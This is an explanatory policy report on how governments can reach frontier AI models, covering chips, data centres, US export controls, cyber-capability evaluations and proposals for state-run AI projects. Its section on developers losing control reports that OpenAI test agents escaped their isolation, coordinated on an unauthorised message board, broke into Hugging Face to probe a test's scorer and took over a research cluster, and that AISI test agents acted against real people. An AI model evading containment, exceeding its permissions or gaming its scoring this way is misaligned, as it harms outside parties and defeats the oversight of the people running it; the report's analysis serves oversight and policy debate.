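# Government access to frontier AI and the risks of hosting its compute abroad

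## What are the parts of a frontier AI project, and who can reach them?

Government access to frontier AI means the ways a state can use, inspect, hold or direct frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies build these models, and none of them owns everything it needs to do so. Chips come from specialised designers and factories, the building that houses them may belong to a property or cloud company, a utility supplies the electricity, and lenders and shareholders provide much of the money. Each of these parties can help or hinder a project through what it supplies, and each answers to the government of the country where it operates.

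Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run models. Some of it is outside the developer's home country, so the government of the host state, the country where the data centre is located, is also involved. The United States has an unusual position because American firms design most of the leading AI chips and American export law still applies to those chips abroad.

### From the chip order to the public release

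A developer in California that wanted to train a new model, then run it partly at home and partly in a data centre abroad, would first place a large order for chips. One company designs the chip, another usually manufactures it, and a third may package and test it. The designer chooses which customers to supply first, but its government can bar some customers from buying at all. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the American chip designer, could sell its second-best AI chip, the H200, to China in exchange for a 25% payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The US government can also restrict the manufacturers. Since November 2026 they have needed a US licence to pass on certain advanced chips anywhere in the world, unless the designer has "approved"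 or "authorised" status under US rules, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The chips go into servers, and the servers go into a data centre, a facility that houses and runs large computer systems and their storage and network equipment. Thousands of servers form a cluster when they are connected by a network fast enough to let them work on a single job. The owner of the building controls the doors, the guards and the cooling. A cloud operator, which may be a different company, assigns machines to customers, replaces broken parts and can suspend an account. The developer may own none of this and rent the cluster instead.

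Training starts with a network of numbers set more or less at random. The cluster feeds text and other data through the network, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, repeating this for weeks or months. The final numbers are the model's weights. They are stored as ordinary computer files, and anyone who copies them and has suitable chips can run the model without having paid for the training. Developers also save intermediate copies during training so that a hardware fault does not destroy the work. Nearly finished weights can therefore be in the data centre's storage well before the model has a release date.

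Inference runs the finished model for users. Each site that does this needs a working copy of the weights in its chips' memory, so a developer that trains at home and uses sites abroad only to serve users has still sent its weights abroad. Training favours one big cluster because the chips must exchange results constantly, while inference spreads more easily over many sites. The line between one cluster and several is not always clear. Holland & Knight point out that the US rule of November 2026 counts separate sites together if a network lets them operate as a single pool.

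All of this takes a great deal of electricity, so the power supplier also has some control over the project. American data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's consumption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). A Texas law of June 2025 requires large users such as data centres to register their backup generators and ensure they can be disconnected remotely from the grid in an emergency, according to an Idaho National Laboratory review of state rules. The law is meant to protect the grid, but a disconnection would also stop a training run once the backup power ran out.

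Investors have no direct access to the systems and exert influence through the conditions they attach to their money. The law firm Katten, in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), advises lenders to data centres to write export-control duties into their loan agreements and to widen the list of events that count as default. Lenders may not follow this advice, but those that do would have a reason to ask who a data centre's customers are.

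The host state has the broadest physical reach. It issues the building permits and the engineers' visas, and its police and courts have authority over the site. A company that obeys US export rules must still obey local law, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of those rules. US officials who carry out checks abroad are to act consistently with the host government's laws as far as possible. An American inspection of a foreign data centre therefore depends in practice on the host's cooperation.

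After testing the model, the developer decides whether to release it, to whom and with which safeguards. Many frontier developers offer only an interface, such as a chat page or a channel through which other companies' programs send requests. Others publish the weights, which they cannot later withdraw from people who have downloaded them.

### Four kinds of access

"Access to a model" can mean four quite different things, and arguments about government access often slide from one to another.

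Using a model through an interface means sending it requests and receiving its answers. The weights stay on machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls. The developer can record the requests, refuse some of them and close the user's account.

Testers may use the same channel before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off so they can see what the model can do without them. They learn about the model, but whether their findings delay a release depends on what the developer has promised or what the law requires.

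Someone who holds the weights can run the model without anyone's permission, and the developer can't cut them off by closing an account. The holder can also train the model further, which may remove its safeguards at a small fraction of the original training cost. But they still need expensive chips to run a frontier model, and a data centre to serve many users.

A person can decide what is trained or released without access to the machines and without ever using the model. A chief executive has this power, as does a board that can overrule the chief executive, and a government has part of it if it can lawfully forbid a release. A thief who steals a copy of the weights gains no say over the developer's next model.

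Large corporate customers can usually only use models through an interface. Some become trusted partners, which are allowed to use a restricted model before, or instead of, the public. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access to its Mythos cybersecurity model, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak.

A cloud partner that serves a developer's model from its own data centres has the weights on its machines, at least in encrypted form. Contracts and security measures normally restrict what its staff can do with them, so the partner may lack the right, or perhaps the practical ability, to make a usable copy. It also ordinarily has no say in what the developer trains next.

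Governments are mostly customers and, in some countries, testers. They usually do not hold the weights of commercial frontier models, though a secret arrangement would be hard to detect from outside. Their role in release decisions is less clear. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which organisations could join the Glasswing and Daybreak lists. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, and the White House described participation as voluntary. If the sources were right, the government had gained a say in release decisions without holding any weights.

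A customer who rents part of a cluster gets computing power, which it may use to train its own model, but no access to other tenants' models. The distinction between renting compute and getting access to a model matters legally in the United States, where export rules developed around things that move from one person or place to another.

### How US export control works

According to Mondaq's *Understanding US Deemed Export Rules*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both commercial and military applications. BIS does this under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

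Part 734 of the EAR covers nearly every item inside the United States and nearly every item of US origin wherever it now is, except published information and goods that other agencies control. It also covers foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content (25% by value for most destinations, 10% for a few, and any amount for certain products), as well as goods that foreign plants make with specified American technology or software. Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose.

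An export licence is permission from BIS to send a controlled item abroad or to a foreign person. Officials review some applications under a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect a refusal, and others under "case-by-case review", which leaves the outcome open. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, January 2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A policy change like this can considerably alter the chance of buying a chip, even if the list of controlled chips stays the same.

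Exports, re-exports and in-country transfers can each require a licence. Shipping the Californian developer's servers from a warehouse in Texas to the Gulf is an export. If a factory in Taiwan assembles the servers and ships them straight to the Gulf, the shipment is a re-export, because an item subject to the EAR moves from one foreign country to another. If the data-centre owner later sells the servers to a buyer in the same country, or puts them to a different use, that is an in-country transfer.

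A deemed export occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there. Nothing has to be shipped, and a conversation or a look at the material can be enough. The release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024). The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. A similar release outside the United States to a national of a third country is a deemed re-export.

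This matters in practice for an AI laboratory with international staff, but its scope is limited. According to export guidance from the University of Pittsburgh, a foreign person in the United States needs no licence merely to operate controlled equipment; the licence requirement applies to the technology and source code behind it. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) records that the control on AI servers did not apply to deemed exports when it first took effect in October 2022.

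Under Part 734, sending unclassified technology or software across a border does not count as an export if it is end-to-end encrypted to a specified standard and the sender does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo. Sharing the decryption key can require the same permission as sharing the contents. A data centre must ordinarily decrypt a model's weights somewhere in its hardware to run the model, so the exemption is more useful for moving and storing weights than for inference.

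Two entries on the control list matter most for AI hardware. Entry 3A090 covers chips that pass certain performance thresholds, whatever their makers call them. In the text published in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the top category begins at a TPP (total processing performance, the measure of chip power in US rules) of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips that also have high performance for their area. A second category covers somewhat weaker chips. Entry 4A090 covers computers, assemblies and components that contain 3A090 chips, so that buyers cannot avoid the control by importing a chip inside a server.

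The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world. BIS never enforced that rule, and formally withdrew it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, keeps the licence requirement for groups of countries that BIS lists on security grounds and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for recipients that have a US headquarters or parent. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for dealings among preapproved entities. Separately, hardware for a restricted-country company, meaning one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, needs a licence wherever the hardware is going.

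The withdrawal also removed the only control-list entry written for model weights. The Diffusion Rule had created that entry, 4E091, so that the Bureau of Industry and Security could control the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Unless another entry covers them, unpublished weights presumably now fall under EAR99, the residual class for items that are subject to the EAR but not named in any entry. Most goods in that class need no licence, but restrictions on particular users and uses can still apply.

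Controls on rented compute, by contrast, have tightened. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside the EAR, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The November rule applies the EAR to large amounts of compute that a data centre supplies to companies from restricted countries. A data-centre owner abroad may now need a US licence because of who its customers are.

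### The parts and their reach

| Part | Who can reach it | What that reach allows |
|---|---|---|
| Chips before delivery | Designer, manufacturer, US government | Refuse, delay or redirect supply |
| Data centre and cluster | Building owner, cloud operator, host state | Enter the site, switch off or remove machines, suspend a customer |
| Electricity | Power supplier, host state | Slow or stop training and inference |
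| Money | Lenders, shareholders | Set conditions or withhold further funds |
| Weights | Developer, cloud operator that stores or runs them, a thief | With a usable copy: run and alter the model without the developer |
| Model behind an interface | Customers, trusted partners, government users and testers | Use or examine the model while the developer permits it |
| Training and release decisions | Developer's management and board, a government with legal power or strong influence | Choose or veto what to train, when to release it and whom to serve |

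## Why would a government want a direct role?

The usual argument for a direct government role is national security. In *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, Richards and Arrington (2026) describe advanced AI systems as having moved from commercial software to strategic national assets. A government that agrees can seek information, by testing models before release, inspecting a developer's security or investigating accidents. It can also seek control over who uses a model, when the developer releases it or whether a training run goes ahead. With some exceptions, the security arguments support seeking information much more strongly than seeking control.

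### Military and intelligence value

Intelligence agencies have an obvious use for a model that can break into computers. They have long collected zero-days, which are flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes several that OpenAI's model found while Irregular was testing it with OpenAI's cooperation. One flaw, in a widely used database system, would let an attacker run commands on the server and read its data. Another let an app on an up-to-date mobile device alter or delete text messages that it only had permission to read. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's main test, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

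An agency can get much of this value by paying for access like any other customer. But an agency planning a covert operation may not want the developer to see its requests, and may prefer to have a copy of the weights on its own machines. Secrecy is a reason to hold a copy, but it gives the agency no particular claim to direct the next training run.

A government may also want control over a model's release to protect its own ability to exploit software flaws. If everyone can use the model to find flaws, software makers will repair them, and an agency that attacks foreign networks will no longer be able to exploit them. Such an agency therefore has some reason to delay a wide release, while hospitals and banks may want the model sooner. The government is responsible for both interests, and outsiders may never learn how it chose between them.

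### Early warning of new attack capability

The public evidence is strongest on cyberattacks, largely because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, publishes much of its work. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", is a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps to get from initial access to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

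In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer Mythos version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the April version had failed to complete. The ranges were fairly easy targets because the networks had no active defenders and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

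The May result came from a later version of the same model. A government that tests each named model once, shortly before launch, could miss a change of that size.

AISI also estimates the length of cyber task that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The exact rate is uncertain, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the newest models solve nearly all of them.

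AISI responded by building harder ranges. Its hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 of 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12 (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 1 December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

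AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for this test. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team watching them, and a configuration mistake let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

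OpenAI had already reached a serious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. A model can meet that threshold in either of two ways:

- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention.
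- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full administrative rights on a hardened operating system. This seems to conflict with Irregular's finding that Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. The two companies may use "hardened" differently.

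OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards, and it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company then released the model on 3 September, two days after announcing the Critical finding. OpenAI had written the threshold, designed the safeguards and judged them good enough. That judgment may well have been right, but a government responsible for protecting power stations and hospitals has good reason to want to see the evidence before release. US officials apply their own classified cyber threshold under Executive Order 14409.

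The warning is useful only if defenders have time to act on it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. Since users can easily remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, defenders may have only about half a year before attackers can use today's best capabilities without those safeguards.

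The NCSC has advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to take offline any old systems they cannot monitor or patch. Governments can also use the models to test their own defences. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used frontier models to search a test copy of the institute's research platform for configuration faults, and found and fixed several real ones.

This work requires access for testers and a reasonable interval before release. The government needs the power to delay a release only if defenders need more time and the developer refuses to wait. Even good access does not guarantee an early public warning. Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI published the results almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

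### Developers may lose control

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and data. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with weaker safeguards than it uses for its products. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions.

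METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, sent investigators to OpenAI afterwards. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

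The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. None of this improved their scores. Some agents that came across the message board declined to take part. Between 13 and 19 July, other agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems and took full administrative control of a research cluster.

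OpenAI had information it could have used to prevent much of this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know the message board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. These tests lacked the monitoring that OpenAI used on much of its other work. OpenAI believes its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

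Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it reported the attack to law enforcement and then disclosed it on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked its models to the attack on 20 July and announced this the next day.

Because the victim was a company that had no part in the experiment, there is a strong case for requiring developers to report such incidents and admit investigators. METR's inquiry shows the limits of a voluntary arrangement. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. OpenAI set the inquiry's scope and could redact non-public information. METR praised OpenAI's openness and said that, except where its report noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing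 important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders had affected some of its decisions in drafting and editing the report. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason for that concern.

The incident is weaker evidence for giving officials control over training. A power to order a stop is useful when a developer knows about a danger and carries on anyway. In July the people responsible at OpenAI did not understand what was happening, and an official who depended on them for information would probably not have understood it either. The decision may also have to be quick. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A legal power to stop a run could still be a backstop, but it would not replace monitoring inside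 the company.

Moving dangerous tests into a government laboratory would not by itself prevent accidents. In August AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, though this was not part of their task. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

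### Rivals may steal models

AISI's tests with safeguards switched off give a rough idea of what a thief could do with stolen weights. The July events also give some reason to doubt developers' defences, because if agents could take over an OpenAI research cluster, a skilled human intruder might also have got far. However, OpenAI's account describes no theft of weights, and the company has since tightened access to them and encrypted saved copies of Astra and similar models.

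A developer has a commercial reason to protect its model's weights. But if a foreign government stole the model and used it for cyberattacks, much of the damage would fall on other people, so the developer may spend less on security than the public would want. This is a reason for compulsory security standards and inspections, which are a limited form of control. A government can also tell developers what its intelligence services know about likely thieves.

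A government's reasons for wanting a direct role do not imply that it should hold the weights itself, because each additional copy must also be guarded. A stolen model loses some of its value as open-weight models catch up, but a lead of several months could matter a great deal to an attacker.

### The state depends on a few suppliers

A government that relies on frontier models for defence depends on companies that can change or withdraw them. OpenAI decided who would get Astra's advanced cyber functions first and warned that its new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work. Even sensible decisions of this kind can leave a government team without its tools in an emergency. There may be few substitutes for the most capable models. So far, OpenAI's two Astra models are the only ones known to have solved Zero Energy, though AISI has not yet tested other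 companies' models on it.

Ordinary purchasing can deal with much of this. A government can pay for guaranteed service, buy from competing developers and keep an open-weight model in reserve. The reserve model would probably be some months behind the leading models, but no supplier could withdraw it. Companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with a large customer. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported in August that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing.

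A government's dependence on an AI service may justify a power to keep that service running for the state in an emergency, but it does not justify deciding which private customers may use the model.

### Rivalry with China

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both come from Chinese developers, so AISI's comparison is also a rough measure of the American lead. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI has few ranges, so it treats the second comparison as weaker evidence. It also cannot say whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

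In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). AISI reported that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

A short lead can support opposite policies. Some people conclude that the government should guard the lead closely, and a few proposals would have the state run the project. Others worry that official approvals would use up the few months that American developers have. Restrictions on American releases would also not affect the weights that Chinese developers publish. DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable than the best closed models, but AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost $1.19 with it, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

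Rivalry with China is a better argument for controlling chips and protecting model weights than for deciding which American customers may use a model. Chip controls and security measures directly limit what China can obtain. A government veto over releases mostly affects Americans, except when it stops a developer from publishing weights that China could build on.

### The case against a direct role

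Private companies built these models without a state directing their research. According to AISI, the best models available two years before its Mythos test could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. If officials had been in charge then, they might easily have backed the wrong approach or slowed down the right one. This is a serious argument against state management of research, but a less persuasive one against oversight, because a company can be very good at building models and still misjudge the risks to outsiders, as OpenAI did in July.

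Agencies also need staff who understand what developers show them. AISI has shown that a government can build such a team, but the Astra models beat even its hardest test on its first use. METR's small team had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents that it said were often unreliable, and it spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits. An agency with few specialists and a small budget might accept whatever the developer told it.

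Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, though some of it is unavoidable because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. AISI disclosed the configuration error in Zero Energy, so outsiders could discount the result accordingly. They could not have done that if the test had been classified. Tucker describes the White House as working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" strategy. Companies keep secrets too. For example, OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' written reasoning.

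The most worrying objection is that officials will use security powers for other purposes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the US executive can keep a model off the market without fixed criteria, published reasons or an appeal. It fears cronyism and the punishment of companies whose products a president considers "too woke" or biased. Cato points to Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, who said that the government would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate". Cato also claims that such a company cannot go to court. This is probably too sweeping, because access to the courts depends on which legal power the government uses. But a company that can sue may decide not to if it expects to need official goodwill.

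Security rules can also protect large companies from competition. A leading developer can afford guarded buildings and a department to handle inspections, while a new competitor may struggle to pay for either. Officials who choose the trusted partners for a restricted model can also favour political friends.

These objections also apply to testing, but less strongly. If a government tester publishes a mistaken report, the developer and other researchers can challenge it. An unexplained veto is much harder to challenge, and the company loses sales while it tries. Where a government needs the power to stop a model, published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would address a good part of Cato's complaint.

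## Should the state run the project itself?

Even when a government can veto releases, a private company still builds the model. Some people want the state to go further and buy shares in the developers or take over the work. This is usually called "nationalisation", but The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word can obscure as much as it clarifies. The state can take at least five different roles, and several involve no change of ownership.

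### Five degrees of involvement

| Role of the state | Who pays for development | Who holds the weights | Who decides on release | Who answers to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Investors and customers, the state among them | Developer | Developer | The developer answers to the state only under its contract |
| Research partner | Both sides, in money, data or computing time | Each side keeps its own models, and an agreement covers joint ones | Developer for its own models, both sides for joint ones | Each side answers to the other for the joint work |
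| Supervisor | Developer | Developer | Developer, unless officials lawfully delay or forbid the release | The developer answers to officials, and officials to the legislature and courts |
| Part-owner | Investors, including the state | Developer | Management and board, plus the state if its shares carry votes or a veto | Management answers to shareholders |
| Operator | Taxpayers, perhaps with private partners | The state, or a contractor under its orders | Officials | Staff answer to the executive, and the executive to the legislature and courts |

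A government can play several of these roles at once. The roles lower in the table commit the state more deeply but do not always give it more control. In 2025 the US government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of Intel, the chip maker, and got no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A similar stake in an AI developer would give officials no say over model releases, and therefore less control than a supervisor with no stake would have.

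But they would have a reason to care about the developer's profits. By early July 2026, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI has since sought, the stake would be worth $70 billion, and a safety delay that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the government $7 billion on paper. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares a government in this position to a referee with a personal stake in the teams (CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). President Trump told TIME "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

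Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes how some advocates want the state to hold a "golden share", which would let it veto decisions that threaten public safety. This would make the state both a part-owner and a supervisor. But a veto based on a private deal may be less secure than one based on a statute. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the administration has announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy them, and that analysts say the legal authority for many of the structures is untested.

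Some developers are asking the government to supervise them. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators who work inside the labs. He also suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one, and giving the government power to block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture", according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan republished as *AI leaders beg* (2026). This is the familiar objection that such rules favour large companies. A law could meet much of it by exempting small models, though safety advocates point out that some small models are dangerous too.

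The president could also veto such a law. According to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes.

### What the Genesis Mission builds

The Genesis Mission is a large American research partnership that people could easily mistake for a state-run AI project. Trump launched it in November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, which compares its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's.

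The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the Energy Department to set up an "American Science and Security Platform". The platform is meant to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, cloud systems, federal scientific data, AI agents that can automate research, and foundation models for particular scientific fields. The department had 270 days to try to show an initial version working on at least one national problem.

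The mission took on 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). (US agencies have called AI in general "Super Intelligence" since September 2026.) One round of awards gave $159 million to 12 projects. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a software model of a fusion device, and a team in San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold so it can train models on the data, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*.

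The order doesn't tell the department to train a general-purpose frontier model or give it a say in when a company releases one. Companies contribute access to their own models instead. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others had pledged $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits by October 2026, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis* (Wilkinson, 2026). Project teams typically keep ownership of their inventions and the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

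The order does call for computers capable of "large-scale model training", so a later administration might try to use the platform for a frontier model, but that would take far more money. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission, but both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft would cap the department's Genesis work at about $468 million. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, says funding limits its impact. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he has also disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.

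The platform could create dangers even without a frontier model. LawAI says oversight needs to be modernised as AI, large datasets and automated laboratories speed up research in fields such as biotechnology, where the same results can be used to cause harm.

### Proposals for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most influential case for having the state run the project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, in the chapter *IV. The Project*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and, soon afterwards, superintelligence, or AI much smarter than humans. He thought a joint venture of cloud companies, AI labs and the government, with ties to the Pentagon like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, was more likely than the military employing the researchers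 directly. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He offered this mainly as a forecast, but he also argued that if the government was going to step in, it should do so early.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human abilities in all cognitive domains. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, but the commission did not set out a specific investment strategy. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, objected that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". The proposal also fit poorly with the mood in Washington at the time, since Axios (2025) found broad appetite for beating China but little for regulating the companies involved.

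Other writers expect "soft nationalization", in which officials gradually add controls over security, staff, customers or computing power until they have the influence they want without owning a developer. Taking over Google or Meta would be very expensive, apart from any legal limits on seizing a company, because each is worth more than a trillion dollars and has built AI into the rest of its business. Events in 2026 fit the soft nationalization forecast better than Aschenbrenner's, although his dates have not yet passed.

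### Would one project be safer from theft?

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies a government project. He doubts that any company could withstand Chinese espionage at full strength. He wants extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work inside guarded government-style facilities, and physical protection for the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, claiming that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab in the United States. Wiblin says only that China may well be stealing weights, which would give it more extensive access to frontier models than the US government has.

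Even if the worst of these claims is right, most of Aschenbrenner's measures don't require a merger. The government could vet staff and guard buildings at several companies, or forbid them to train more capable models until they meet its security standards. The argument for one project assumes that officials can protect one developer well enough but not several.

The research organisation Forethought doubts this premise in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more resources for each. But a large enough project could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined. It would also be a more valuable target, so it might face more serious attacks, and sooner. Forethought expects a merger to protect weights better against less capable thieves than against China, which has the resources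 to try harder in response.

### Would it slow the race or speed it up?

A project with no rivals in the United States would have less reason to neglect safety in order to finish first. Forethought thinks the gain could be small, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also improves safety in some ways. For example, companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

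The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips might lengthen the American lead and allow the project to pause if it found a safety problem. This would only work if the merged project moved faster than the separate companies and China didn't match the increase. The leaders who had justified the project as a race would then have to be willing to give up some of their lead. Forethought thinks China would probably speed up, and might try to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan.

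There is also some reason to doubt that the project would be faster. Aschenbrenner recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard blamed official sluggishness for delaying the atomic bomb by at least a year. The Genesis Mission's budget trouble suggests that Congress can still be slow to fund even a popular programme.

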